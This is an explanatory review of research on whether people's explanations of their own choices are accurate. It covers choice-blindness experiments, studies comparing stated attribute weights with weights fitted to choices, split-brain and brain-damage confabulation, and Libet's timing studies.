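If people come to prefer the swapped picture, the experiment has changed the preference they are asked about. Johansson, Hall and Sikström (2008), in *From Change Blindness to Choice Blindness*, reported such a shift in ratings people gave immediately after a swap. Taya and colleagues point out that people in that study always rated the supposedly chosen face first, so the order of the ratings might explain the result.

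Taya and colleagues therefore waited until all the choices were over, about six minutes later on average, and then had people rate the faces in random order. They measured how much higher people rated the face they had really chosen than the one they had rejected. This difference is given in standard deviations, which measure how much each person's ratings varied.

| Type of trial | Same day | About two weeks later |
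|---|---|---|
| Choice without an explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Real choice, explained | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Swapped choice, explained | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Explaining a real choice strengthened people's preference for the face they had chosen. When they explained a swapped choice, their preference for the original face weakened, though on average they still preferred it. Two weeks later, the differences between the three types of trial were no longer statistically significant. The experiment can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of believing that one had chosen the face.

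Swaps can also change what people say they remember. Stille and colleagues showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping, asked them to judge statements such as "The older man wears glasses", and secretly altered three of each person's answers. Most people accepted and justified at least some of the altered answers, and most of these people later changed their account of the film to match. But in the experiment by Sagana and colleagues, people adopted fewer than 3% of the altered ratings as their own. These participants already knew that some of the ratings were false, which may have made them more careful.

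### Why ordinary explanations may be different

These experiments show that people can give fluent reasons for a choice they did not make, whether or not they noticed the swap. Johansson and colleagues also consider a more radical conclusion. If explanations of real and swapped choices are so hard to tell apart, perhaps people normally make up their reasons, and we need special evidence to conclude that an explanation is truthful.

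But explanations that sound alike can come from different processes. Johansson and colleagues themselves cite research on lying in which it was hard to tell from the wording whether a speaker was making things up. Untrained people could hardly distinguish lies from true statements, and carefully tuned software was right only 60 to 65% of the time.

A swap also puts a person in a situation that rarely arises otherwise, where the evidence in front of her contradicts what she just did. Suppose a clerk mistakenly records that the nurse asked for night shifts when she asked for days. When her manager asks why, she trusts the record and says that nights are quieter. She has made up a reason, but if the record had been correct, she might have remembered comparing the shifts and given her real reason. People who invent reasons when their memory fails may not do so when it works.

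The experiments don't show that people explain their real choices from memory either. When someone is holding the photograph she chose and says she liked the woman's eyes, she may be remembering what attracted her or describing what she sees, and her answer would be the same either way. The researchers did not measure how much the eyes had influenced her choice, so they could not tell whether her answer was accurate.

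## Comparing self-reports with models fitted to choices

Researchers need more than one choice from a person to learn how much a woman's eyes influenced which photograph that person chose. Psychologists once compared stockbrokers' self-reports with many of their judgements. Psychologists now have better models of how people choose.

### Working out weights from choices

Suppose the nurse is looking for a flat near her new hospital. She compares flats on size, quiet and kitchen, each scored from 0 to 1. A simple model gives each flat a value,

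*V* = (*w*₁ × size) + (*w*₂ × quiet) + (*w*₃ × kitchen),

in which the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ represent how much she cares about each feature. If she always picks the flat with the higher value, even four choices reveal something about the weights.

| Flat A is better on | Flat B is better on | She picks | So |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, by 0.4 | Quiet, by 0.6 | A | *w*₂ is less than 0.67 × *w*₁ |
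| Size, by 0.2 | Quiet, by 0.6 | B | *w*₂ is more than 0.33 × *w*₁ |
| Quiet, by 0.4 | Kitchen, by 0.8 | A | *w*₃ is less than 0.5 × *w*₂ |
| Quiet, by 0.1 | Kitchen, by 0.8 | B | *w*₃ is more than 0.125 × *w*₂ |

If we set the weight of size at 1, the weight of quiet must lie between 0.33 and 0.67, and that of the kitchen between about 0.04 and 0.33. More choices would narrow these ranges. Real people are not perfectly consistent, so researchers usually assume only that a bigger difference in value makes the better flat a more likely choice:

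probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(*V*_A − *V*_B))).

When *β* is 0, she is equally likely to choose either flat, and when it is very large, she almost always chooses the better one. A computer searches for the weights and the *β* that best account for her choices.

Suppose the fitted weights are 1 for size, 0.5 for quiet and 0.2 for the kitchen. The nurse then rates how much she cared about each feature on a scale from 0 to 100, giving size 80, quiet 60 and the kitchen 10. The correlation between her ratings and the weights is 0.93. If she had wrongly put quiet first, with ratings of 60, 80 and 10, the correlation would still have been 0.58. The correlation can therefore be fairly high even when someone is wrong about which feature mattered most.

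Her choices also give clues about her method. In the first two rows, A is bigger and B is quieter. The only change between the rows is how much bigger A is, yet she chooses differently. Unless she made a mistake, she was not deciding by size alone, by quiet alone, or just by noting which flat was better on each feature. She was also not treating size and quiet as equally important, or she would have picked B both times.

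### One hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, turned this idea into the Awareness of Choice Processes task. Americans recruited online made 100 choices between two hypothetical homes to rent, or between two real films, each described in a table of nine attributes. They had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Those who chose between films had to watch the trailer of one of their picks afterwards, so their choices had a small consequence.

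Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and said how well each described what they had done:

- deciding on a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute that counted at all
- noting which option was better on each attribute, but not by how much

Some of the shortcuts can be combined, which makes six possible methods, including the full weighted sum. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used the weighted sum. Morris and colleagues fitted all six methods to each person's choices and found that only 40% of people used it. They also tried the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods and weights they knew. The procedure recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of the simulated choosers.

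Five studies used the task, with 1,144 people in total. People reported on their own choices in three of the studies and on someone else's in the other two.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reporting on themselves | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
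| The same, for each person's three weightiest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Reported the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Observers' average correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. These people get a perfect correlation by naming that attribute, but the averages fall only slightly when they are excluded. People's high correlations also did not come only from knowing which attributes they had ignored, although for films the correlation among the three most heavily weighted attributes was modest.

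People were much less accurate about their method. They were right two to three times as often as random guessing would be (one time in six), but more than half still got at least one shortcut wrong. The model-fitting also makes mistakes, though judging by the simulations, far too few to account for all of these errors.

Nisbett and Wilson would find the results for methods harder to explain than those for weights. They always granted that people know their own evaluations better than observers do, and asking people how much they cared about size is close to asking for an evaluation. But asking whether they compared two homes on one attribute or on nine is asking about the process that led to the choice.

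Morris and colleagues also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The specialists underestimated what people know about their weights, even though they were told that participants had been asked to pay attention. They also predicted, on average, that 36% of people would report their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

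### People who watched the same choices

Nisbett and Bellows gave their observers only general questions to answer, whereas Morris and colleagues showed each observer all 100 of one chooser's decisions. The observer pressed the same button the chooser had pressed for each decision, then answered the same questions about that person. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy, which the choosers had not been offered.

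The choosers still did better. For homes, their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. The choosers were also 24 to 35% more likely to name the whole method correctly. The observers had the same common beliefs about how people choose homes and had seen the same behavior, so neither those beliefs nor Bem's idea that people infer their attitudes from their own behavior can easily explain the difference. The observers may have paid less attention than the choosers, but the bonus was meant to prevent that.

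The choosers' high correlations may partly reflect knowledge that observers share. Suppose everyone weights size at about 0.8, quiet at about 0.5 and the kitchen at about 0.1, with small differences between people. Anyone who says "size, then quiet, then the kitchen" will score close to 1 without knowing anything particular about herself. For homes, observers reached about 0.63 from shared knowledge and what they had seen, so only the difference between that and the choosers' 0.80 could reflect something private.

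The choosers may have had private knowledge of something other than the process behind their choices. The nurse may know that she sleeps badly after night shifts, and could have predicted before she saw any flats that quiet would matter to her. Her report could then match the fitted weights without being based on the process that produced her choices.

Morris and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. If choosers relied on theories about people like themselves, such as a Manhattanite's belief that she will give up space for location, observers who resembled them demographically should have shared those theories and been more accurate. Demographic similarity explained only about 1% of the variation in observers' accuracy. This is reasonable evidence against theories that people share with others of the same background, but it is barely relevant to the nurse's knowledge of her own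 sleep, which another woman of her age, race and income wouldn't have.

Another check comes closer to ruling out the possibility that people relied on memories of past choices or theories about them. If they had, those with more experience of renting homes or choosing films should have been more accurate, but they were not. The study also presented the choices in tables unlike anything people see when looking for a home. But the nurse could know that she hates noise without ever having rented a flat. Morris and colleagues accept that their data do not rule out such explanations. They suggest changing how people choose in ways nobody would predict, for instance with subtle visual cues, and testing whether people can report the change.

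### Motives that changed

*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (Carlson and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to such a test, though it concerns motives. Its five experiments, with 2,191 people, compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences inferred from their choices, some of which involved helping others. A smaller study, *Self-inferred desires to benefit self and other* (Carlson, Yu and Crockett, 2020), had already found that 71 people's reports of their desires tracked how they divided benefits between themselves and a charity.

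In the larger set of experiments, the reports correlated strongly with the revealed preferences and were more accurate than observers' inferences. When the researchers shifted people's social preferences, the reports shifted accordingly. A person who was merely repeating a long-standing belief about herself, such as "I am generous", would not have changed her report. This answers part of the objection about private background knowledge, but it does not exclude causal bypassing, because people may have guessed how the manipulation usually affects people.

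People were also biased in a predictable direction. Those whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they wanted to help others. Choices between kitchens give people little reason to flatter themselves, so the accuracy Morris and colleagues found may not extend to choices that reflect on their character. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be motivated to remain ignorant of their social biases, or may know about them and prefer not to report them.

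### Weaker results

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) used much the same design and drew the opposite conclusion. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, they asked people to choose 14 times among three hypothetical high schools and then say how much weight they had given to each attribute. Across four studies, the average correlation between the stated weights and those fitted to people's choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Parents of high school pupils did no better than other people. In about one-sixth to one-fifth of choices, the stated and fitted weights favored different schools.

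Unlike Morris and colleagues, Cash and Oppenheimer calculated correlations for one attribute at a time, testing whether the people who said they gave it more weight really did. Knowing the order in which most people rank the attributes therefore doesn't help anyone score well. The fitted weights are also less precise, because each person made only 14 choices. To estimate the correlations that perfect self-knowledge would produce, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights. The simulated people's correlations averaged only 0.77 to 0.79 in the first three studies, which makes that range the fair benchmark for real people. Real people fell well short of it.

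In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), 825 people chose among jobs, homes, colleges or romantic partners. The average correlations between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their choices were between 0.48 and 0.51. Simulated people with perfect self-knowledge reached only 0.59 to 0.65, and the gap was statistically clear only for homes. The gap was clear in every domain when measured by how often stated and fitted weights predicted different choices, which was 14 to 17% of the time for real people and 6 to 7% for simulated ones. For songs, the average correlation was 0.39.

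The size of such a correlation also depends on the analysis. *Evaluating Metacognition in Subjective, Multi-attribute Choice*, the same team's first presentation of a home-buying study, reported average correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 on two successive days. Each person's weights had to add up to 100%, so raising one lowered the others, which can create false agreement. Transforming the weights to remove this effect reduced the correlations to 0.54 and 0.53 in the published version.

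Self-reports look much less accurate in some studies of other kinds of choice, but at least one of these studies may have collected too few choices to test them. *What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, asked 471 people to make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes. Only 12.9% correctly named the attribute that mattered most in their choices, when guessing would give about 11%. But more than half of the participants' choices matched no systematic strategy. If 27 choices are too few to show which attribute someone relied on, even a person who names it correctly can be scored as wrong. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that they needed that many.

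Doctors in *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy* (2026) rated seven factors as almost equally important, giving each between 12.6% and 15.8% of the total. In their choices, fetal safety accounted for 71% of the total weight. This gap may show poor self-knowledge, but percentages based on choices depend on the options offered. If the medicines differ greatly in safety and only slightly in price, safety will determine most choices, even for a doctor who rightly says she usually considers price too.

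Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied a more natural task. 1,396 people rated the importance of seven qualities, such as being factual or creative, then talked to AI systems and rated several answers to the same question. When the researchers measured the qualities from the text of the answers, people's stated priorities did not predict which answers they favoured. But people who rated a quality as important did favour answers from systems that other participants perceived as strong on it. People may have known what they valued, while the text measures failed to capture what they meant by it.

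Length, formatting and other features that the survey had not mentioned were at least as closely linked to the ratings as the text measures were. Some people evidently knew something about how length affected their ratings, because those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight. Chen and colleagues compared ratings with general priorities, not with explanations of particular choices, so a mismatch would not show confabulation.

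### Why some people do better

In the studies by Morris and colleagues, individual accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance. Some methods may be easier to describe than others, some people's choices fit the models better, and some people understood the questions better. Together, these differences explained at most about a quarter of the variation in accuracy.

The researchers then tried to predict the accuracy of people's reports from tests of attention and reasoning, experience with the kind of choice, and questionnaires on how well people think they understand themselves. None of these did so after correction for the number of comparisons. So a person's confidence in her own insight seems to be a poor guide to how well she can describe how she chooses. Participants in Cash and Oppenheimer's studies rated the accuracy of their stated weights at around 80 out of 100, although their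 reports matched their choices only moderately.

Some of the variation must be noise, which is hard to predict, because each person's correlation rests on just nine pairs of numbers. Cash and Oppenheimer tested the same people twice, about a day apart, and the gap between their stated and fitted weights in the first test correlated 0.59 with the gap in the second. This suggests that the gap really does differ between people but is measured imprecisely. Morris and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how closely people attend to their own thinking while they choose, which would fit Ericsson and Simon's model, but they have not yet tested this.

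### What the fitted model leaves out

All these studies judge a person's report against a model of her behaviour, but choices alone cannot establish that the model describes how she decided. Morris and colleagues treat as correct whichever of six methods best fits her choices. If the nurse rejected every noisy flat and then compared the rest on size, none of the six would describe her exactly, and a truthful report could count as an error. Morris and colleagues also assume that people keep the same weights throughout and that attributes do not interact. They argue that such simplifications add noise, so people's real accuracy is probably higher than the study's figures. That is plausible as long as the errors in the model are unrelated to the errors in the reports.

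The exact weights that a fitted model gives to features may reflect the model more than the person. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people chose which patient should receive a kidney. Many said that weighing features best described how they had decided, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

A self-report can disagree with a fitted model and still be right. The weights that Cash and Oppenheimer fitted to people's choices of homes correlated only 0.47 from one day to the next, whereas the weights people stated correlated 0.76. The fitted weights predicted 93% of the choices they were fitted to, compared with 82% for the stated weights. For the next day's choices, the figures were 84% and 82%, so much of the model's apparent advantage came from fitting the peculiarities of 14 choices. Cash and Oppenheimer attribute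 most of the instability to people applying their preferences inconsistently, and their simulations support this. Even so, someone who correctly reports what she generally cares about will look mistaken if her choices on a particular day were erratic.

A person's report can also match the fitted model when both omit an influence on the choice. Morris and colleagues asked only about the nine attributes they used to fit the choices, and they shuffled the positions of the homes and the attributes. If the nurse slightly favoured whichever home was on the left, her fitted weights would therefore barely change, and nobody would ask her about position. She could score 0.80 and still be as unaware of the effect of position as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were. High accuracy about the attributes in a table is thus compatible with the earlier findings about causes that people did not think of.

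The instruction to pay attention may have changed the choices as well as the reports. Someone who expects to think about how she chooses may adopt a rule she can put into words, such as "take the bigger one", and repeat it when asked. Her report could then be grounded, since the rule produced both her choices and her answer, but she might have no such rule when choosing a real home. Cash and Oppenheimer think long series of choices also push people towards simple rules. Morris and colleagues reply that people who used more complicated strategies were accurate too, and that repetition could just as well make choices habitual and harder to report.

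Researchers have to infer the weights a person gives to different factors from her choices, because they cannot set those weights themselves. They have set such weights only in language models, by training the models on choices generated from random weights, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes.

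## Explanations given after brain damage or split-brain surgery

An operation for epilepsy has given experimenters unusual control over the cause of a single choice. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to stop seizures from spreading. Patients seemed so normal afterwards that Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at Caltech, wondered what the bundle was for, according to *A little history goes a long way*. He performed the operation on cats and monkeys and also cut the crossing between their optic nerves, which left each eye connected to only one half of the brain. He could then train an animal through one eye and test it through the other.

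Human patients' optic nerves are left intact, so experimenters choose which hemisphere receives a picture by where they show it. Both eyes send information about the right half of the visual field to the left hemisphere, and information about the left half to the right hemisphere (*Spheres of Influence*, Scientific American). *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes a set-up in which the patient stares at a dot in the centre of a screen while a word or picture appears to one side for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for him to look straight at it. If it appears on the left, only the right hemisphere receives it.

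The right hemisphere largely controls the left hand, but in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. After split-brain surgery, a picture shown on the left can therefore guide the left hand while the hemisphere that produces the spoken explanation has no information about it. Provided that no information crosses by another route, experimenters know that the picture influenced this person's choice and that the speaking hemisphere couldn't have noticed. When they plant a hint in other experiments, they can't tell which people it influenced or whether those people could have noticed.

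### The claw and the shovel

In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga, who had worked on split brains at Caltech, and his student Joseph LeDoux tested a new group of patients in New England. They towed a camper trailer to the patients' homes and used it as a laboratory, LeDoux recalls in Huggett's interview *Joseph LeDoux, the split brain and a traveling magic show* (2024). Until then, experimenters had mostly asked patients to identify what they saw. Gazzaniga says in MPR News' *The roots of consciousness* (2017) that his team began asking patients to pick a related picture and then explain the choice.

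In the best-known test, one patient saw two pictures at the same moment and pointed to a card with each hand.

| | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Picture received | Chicken claw | Snow scene |
| Hand it controls | Right | Left |
| Card chosen | Chicken | Shovel |
| His explanation | The claw goes with the chicken | The shovel is for cleaning the chicken shed |

He correctly explained why he chose the chicken. His left hand had almost certainly chosen the shovel because of the snow, but the hemisphere that controlled his speech had received only the image of the claw. He could also see which card his left hand was pointing to. An observer who had seen the claw and the two cards, but not the snow, could have given the same explanation.

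This is stronger evidence of confabulation than a difference between groups of shoppers, because we know what caused a particular person's choice, why his answer could not draw on that cause, and what it probably drew on instead. But the wording of his answer matters, and published accounts differ. In LeDoux's version, he says that he saw a claw, "so I pointed to a chicken", which gives a cause for his choice. In Gazzaniga's version, in a caption published by The Planetary Society, he says that the claw "goes with" the chicken, which only explains why the cards match. In both versions he then says that "you need" a shovel to clean the shed. If he thought he was being asked how the pictures fitted together, he gave a sensible answer and made no claim about what had moved his hand.

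A more careful experiment could settle this. Experimenters could ask "What made your left hand point to that?" and sometimes replace the snow with a vegetable garden, so that the patient's left hand still chose the shovel but for a different reason. If he mentioned the chicken shed both times, his explanation would not depend on the cause of the choice. They could also change the claw while keeping the snow. If his explanation then changed, it would show that he had based it on the claw.

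### The interpreter

LeDoux says the claw case led him and Gazzaniga to the idea that people act and then interpret the action to fit whatever else is on their minds, and that they do this all the time. Gazzaniga called the process responsible the interpreter and placed it in the left hemisphere. It combines whatever information reaches it, including the sight of the person's own behaviour, into a single story.

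LeDoux also suggests that people feel a conflict when they see themselves do something they did not control, and that they relieve it by changing their account of why they did it. His example is a man who says something to his partner that he did not mean, and then either apologises or pretends that he meant it. But the interpreter could work without any such discomfort. It might simply fill in a connection whenever one is missing, as people do when they read a story with a gap in it.

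The left hemisphere controls speech, so spoken explanations would come from it whether or not it had a special capacity for explanation. To show that it has one, experimenters have to test each hemisphere in ways that don't rely on talking. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* describes an experiment in which Gazzaniga and Smylie showed each hemisphere pictures of a saucepan and then water. Patients could infer "boiling water" when the left hemisphere saw the pictures, but not when the right did. In *Dissociating Processes Supporting Causal Perception and Causal Inference in the Brain*, Roser, Fugelsang and colleagues compared two split-brain patients with people with intact brains. They found that seeing one event cause another and inferring a cause depend on different hemispheres, with inference on the left. These results support a left-hemisphere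 capacity for causal reasoning, but they don't show that people use it to explain their own choices.

The right hemisphere may have preferences that never reach speech. LeDoux and colleagues studied P.S., a boy whose right hemisphere could understand language and answer questions by arranging Scrabble letters, but could not produce speech. They asked him aloud what "blank" he would pick, replacing the word "job", which they flashed only to his right hemisphere. He spelled out "automobile race", but when they asked him in the ordinary way, he said he would be a draftsman. If his right hemisphere had made a career choice, his spoken answer could have been wrong about what he wanted as well as why he wanted it.

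However, P.S. had severe convulsions at about the age of two, which began in the left side of his brain, and his right hemisphere had more language than that of any other split-brain patient then known. LeDoux and colleagues say his case shows what can exist in a right hemisphere, not what normally does. His right hand also occasionally helped with the spelling, so the two hemispheres were not working entirely independently.

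Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) asked TJ, a woman with a completely severed corpus callosum, to copy patterns with coloured cubes (*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*). With her right hand she could not even arrange four cubes in a square, and after some effort she said there was something wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and quickly copied most of the patterns. Bekir and colleagues suggest that she was rationalising her failure, but they call the observation anecdotal. She attempted only two patterns with her right hand.

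Her explanation may have been more accurate than they allow. The left hemisphere is often poor at arranging shapes in space, and someone who can't make sense of a simple pattern might reasonably describe this as a problem with her vision. Her success with the left hand shows that her eyes were working, but she may still have had something relevant to report about the first attempt.

### Denial of paralysis and false memories

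After a stroke, some people deny that they are paralysed, a condition neurologists call anosognosia. It usually follows damage to the right hemisphere, often to frontal and parietal areas or the connections beneath them. A woman who can't move her left arm may insist that she has just raised it, or say that she isn't moving it because it is tired. Her doctor knows that the arm stays still because the stroke paralysed it.

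*The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* proposes that right-brain damage cuts the interpreter off from the right hemisphere. On this theory, the part of the brain that produces a patient's explanation never receives the information that her arm has failed to move, so she goes on assuming that it works. TJ's case shows that missing input can lead to a sincere but false statement about one's own body. When Bekir and colleagues put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing, but she could point accurately with the same hand to where they had touched it.

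Missing input alone is unlikely to explain the belief of the woman with the stroke, because she has other evidence. She can often look at her arm, and her doctor tells her that it is paralysed. Someone whose arm has gone numb after an injection finds out by trying to use it. Some patients neglect everything on their left, which would reduce their evidence, but patients without this neglect must also be failing to check their belief against what they see and hear.

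Patients may also deny their paralysis because the truth is too distressing to accept. That would explain excuses such as tiredness, but not why denial is more common when the left side is paralysed than when the right side is, since a wish to be healthy shouldn't depend much on which side is affected. The difference is hard to measure, however, because damage that paralyses the right side often impairs speech too, which makes patients hard to interview.

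People with damaged memories can explain things that never happened. Bortolotti describes Henry, whose memory was impaired by damage to the front of his brain. He had been married for 30 years but said it had been four months. When someone asked how he could already have four children, he said they were adopted, which they were not. Researchers call his first mistake primary confabulation and the story he told to defend it secondary confabulation.

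According to Rolls, confabulation is common after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and after damage to the hippocampal memory system, as in Korsakoff's psychosis, a disorder associated with alcoholism. He suggests that patients confabulate partly because the signal from memory is unusually weak, so they make up something plausible to keep a consistent picture of themselves. But many people with severe memory loss say that they don't remember. A second fault therefore seems necessary, and it is usually thought to be a failure to check memories. Memory constantly brings up fragments that belong to another time or place, and frontal systems normally reject the ones that don't fit. When those systems fail, a patient who remembers being newly married could believe it is still true.

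Henry's reasoning made some sense, because adoption would explain how a man could have four children after four months of marriage. He made his second answer consistent with his first, but did not treat the children as evidence that the first was wrong. He gained nothing obvious by understating the length of his marriage, so a wish to look good does not explain the original mistake, though a wish to avoid embarrassment may have contributed to his defence of it.

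Less has to have gone wrong in the claw case, because nothing the patient could see contradicted his story. He could have reasoned well from the information he had. But he might still have noticed that he could not remember choosing the shovel, and said so. He didn't say "I don't know", and healthy people often don't either, which is why the interpreter seems relevant to them.

### How divided the patients were

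Most split-brain research comes from a small group of patients who have taken part in experiments for decades. Myers (1984) lists the standard worries that the patients differ from one another and that long-term epilepsy or the missing connections may have made their brains abnormal. Myers argues that the patients are still likely to be representative, because they have little other brain damage and had the operation well after each hemisphere had taken on its usual functions. This argument does not apply to P.S., whose seizures began in early childhood.

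Over the years, patients also develop other ways of sharing information between the hemispheres, compensation that *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* lists among the main effects of the surgery. Some of these may work outside the brain. In one experiment, researchers flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. Each hemisphere had drawn its own item in turn on the same sheet of paper, so the two were combined on the page and not in his brain. When the words were "sky" and "scraper", he did not draw a tall building.

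De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, review evidence that the division is less complete than textbooks suggest. Patients can use speech or either hand to report that something has appeared anywhere in the visual field, and where it was. Patients in early experiments who said they had seen nothing on the left may have meant that they could not tell what had appeared there. In some experiments, patients responded about equally well with either hand, although what they could recognise depended on the side where it appeared.

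De Haan and colleagues discuss three explanations for this unity, which could all be true:

- Connections deeper in the brain, which surgeons leave intact, may carry some information across.
- Each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side.
- The hemispheres may cue each other through small movements, for instance of the eyes or face.

All three affect the claw case. If the left hemisphere could direct the left arm, the patient might have chosen the shovel because he was thinking of a chicken shed. That is far-fetched, given how well a shovel suits snow, but a single choice can't rule it out. If he knew that something had flashed on the left, he had a reason to doubt his story.

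Bekir and colleagues tested for these divisions in a new group of four patients. Three had a completely severed corpus callosum. In the fourth, BT, the surgeon had left about one centimetre intact at the back, part of a region called the splenium. They expected BT's hemispheres to share visual information but not information about touch, because anatomists had linked touch to fibres further forward.

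| | BT (partial) | NR (complete) | TJ (complete) | LJ (complete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since surgery | 6 to 7 years | 6 months | 34 months | 26 months |
| Fingers counted on the left side of vision | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Touches located on the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Touches matched on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
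| Objects named by touch, right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Objects named by touch, left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

BT performed as if his whole corpus callosum were intact, and brain imaging is consistent with this. Volz, a member of the team, reports that the usual coordination between the hemispheres broke down after complete surgery but survived where less than a centimetre of the splenium remained. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* draws the same conclusion from the new patients' scans.

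Having far longer to recover than the others may also have helped BT. Bekir and colleagues note that some earlier patients with only the splenium left still had trouble with particular tasks in tests within six months of surgery. They think the remaining fibres allowed BT's brain to reorganise. The university's announcement, *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), goes further and says that even minimal connections "can unify consciousness". The tests measured whether information crossed between the hemispheres, not whether consciousness was unified.

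The three complete cases support the classic picture, but many of the scores come from only a few trials. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand, and Bekir and colleagues count this as no better than chance because they set the chance of a correct guess at one in five. Unless he knew which five objects to expect, his chance was much lower, and three correct answers would suggest that some information had got through. Bekir and colleagues also take their results as evidence against the claim that patients can respond equally well with either hand. But other researchers had found this by asking patients to point with each hand at something seen on only one side, and Bekir and colleagues never ran that test.

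Anyone who repeats the claw test therefore needs to check how completely each patient's hemispheres are separated, using scans as well as the surgeon's report. If a centimetre of uncut fibres can carry the missing information, an operation intended to be complete may still leave the speaking hemisphere with access to the cause of a choice.

### From patients to healthy people

Gazzaniga applies the idea of the interpreter to everyone. "We're constantly explaining ourselves to ourselves," he says in BrainFacts' *Splitting the Human Brain In Two*. The famous example is weak support for such a broad claim because it usually appears as a single exchange, without a count of how often patients gave false explanations, gave true ones, or said they did not know.

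Even many such errors would not show that healthy people are usually wrong about themselves. The patient's remark about the chicken was correct, and if the interpreter produced it, the interpreter was accurate when it had the relevant information. Its errors could therefore come from missing information rather than a faulty method. The nurse's hemispheres are connected, so whatever produces her explanation may have access to all the facts about pay, work and distance that influenced her.

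But healthy people may infer their reasons only when their memory fails, as people handed a swapped photograph perhaps do. The patient may have remembered seeing the claw and choosing the chicken, and inferred a reason only for choosing the shovel. Split-brain errors therefore don't show whether healthy people also infer their reasons when their memory is intact.

To decide between these views, researchers would need to test whether the process that produces false explanations also produces correct ones. If it does, interfering with it should make both kinds harder to give, and misleading cues should affect even people who have good information about the real cause. If the process is only a fallback, such cues should affect those people much less. The interference test is difficult because it must not simply disrupt speech, and much of the relevant reasoning takes place in the same hemisphere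 as speech.

The tests BT took did not ask him to explain a choice, but experimenters could show him the claw and the snow and ask him to explain his choice of picture. If he said that the shovel was for the snow, it would show that a centimetre of fibres is enough to turn a false explanation into a true one. It would not show whether he had remembered his reason or inferred it from better information, because he would be aware of both the snow scene and the shovel. Experimenters can also use electrical stimulation to cause behaviour in people whose hemispheres are fully connected, though it too may bypass the information that a true explanation would need.

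## Recording and stimulating the living brain

In most people the hemispheres are connected, so experimenters cannot hide the cause of a choice from the half of the brain that explains it. They can instead record what happens in the brain before someone acts, or pass a current through part of it and see what the person does and says. The most famous recording study asked people when they had decided to move, but didn't ask them why.

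### When people feel that they are deciding

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked six students to flex the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. Each student watched a spot of light circling a dial every 2.56 seconds, and afterwards said where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow electrical change that builds up before voluntary movements, and electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active. The researchers could measure the readiness potential only by averaging over about 40 movements at a time. One student's signals were mostly too poor to use.

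In 20 series where every movement felt spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Across all the series, students placed their first awareness of wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before muscle activity. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. In five other spontaneous series, the main electrical change began only 270 milliseconds before the movement, so it preceded the reported wish by less than a tenth of a second.

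The conclusion depends on how well people can date an experience by a moving spot. When Libet and colleagues gave the students faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable times, the students dated them about 50 milliseconds too early on average, a small error compared with the usual gap. But they dated their own movements about 85 milliseconds before the muscle became active. *Decoding time from space*, a review of the clock method, recounts Libet's view that people become aware of a sensation about half a second after it is detected, then date it back to when it happened. If experiences of deciding work in a similar way, the reported time is a reconstruction.

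It is also unclear which mental event the students were timing. The researchers described the experience to them as an "urge", "intention" or "decision", and the students mostly settled on "wanting" or "urge". Someone can feel an urge without having decided anything. *The performance of mind* argues that the students had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. A student asked why he moved his wrist could have correctly answered that the researchers had asked him to.

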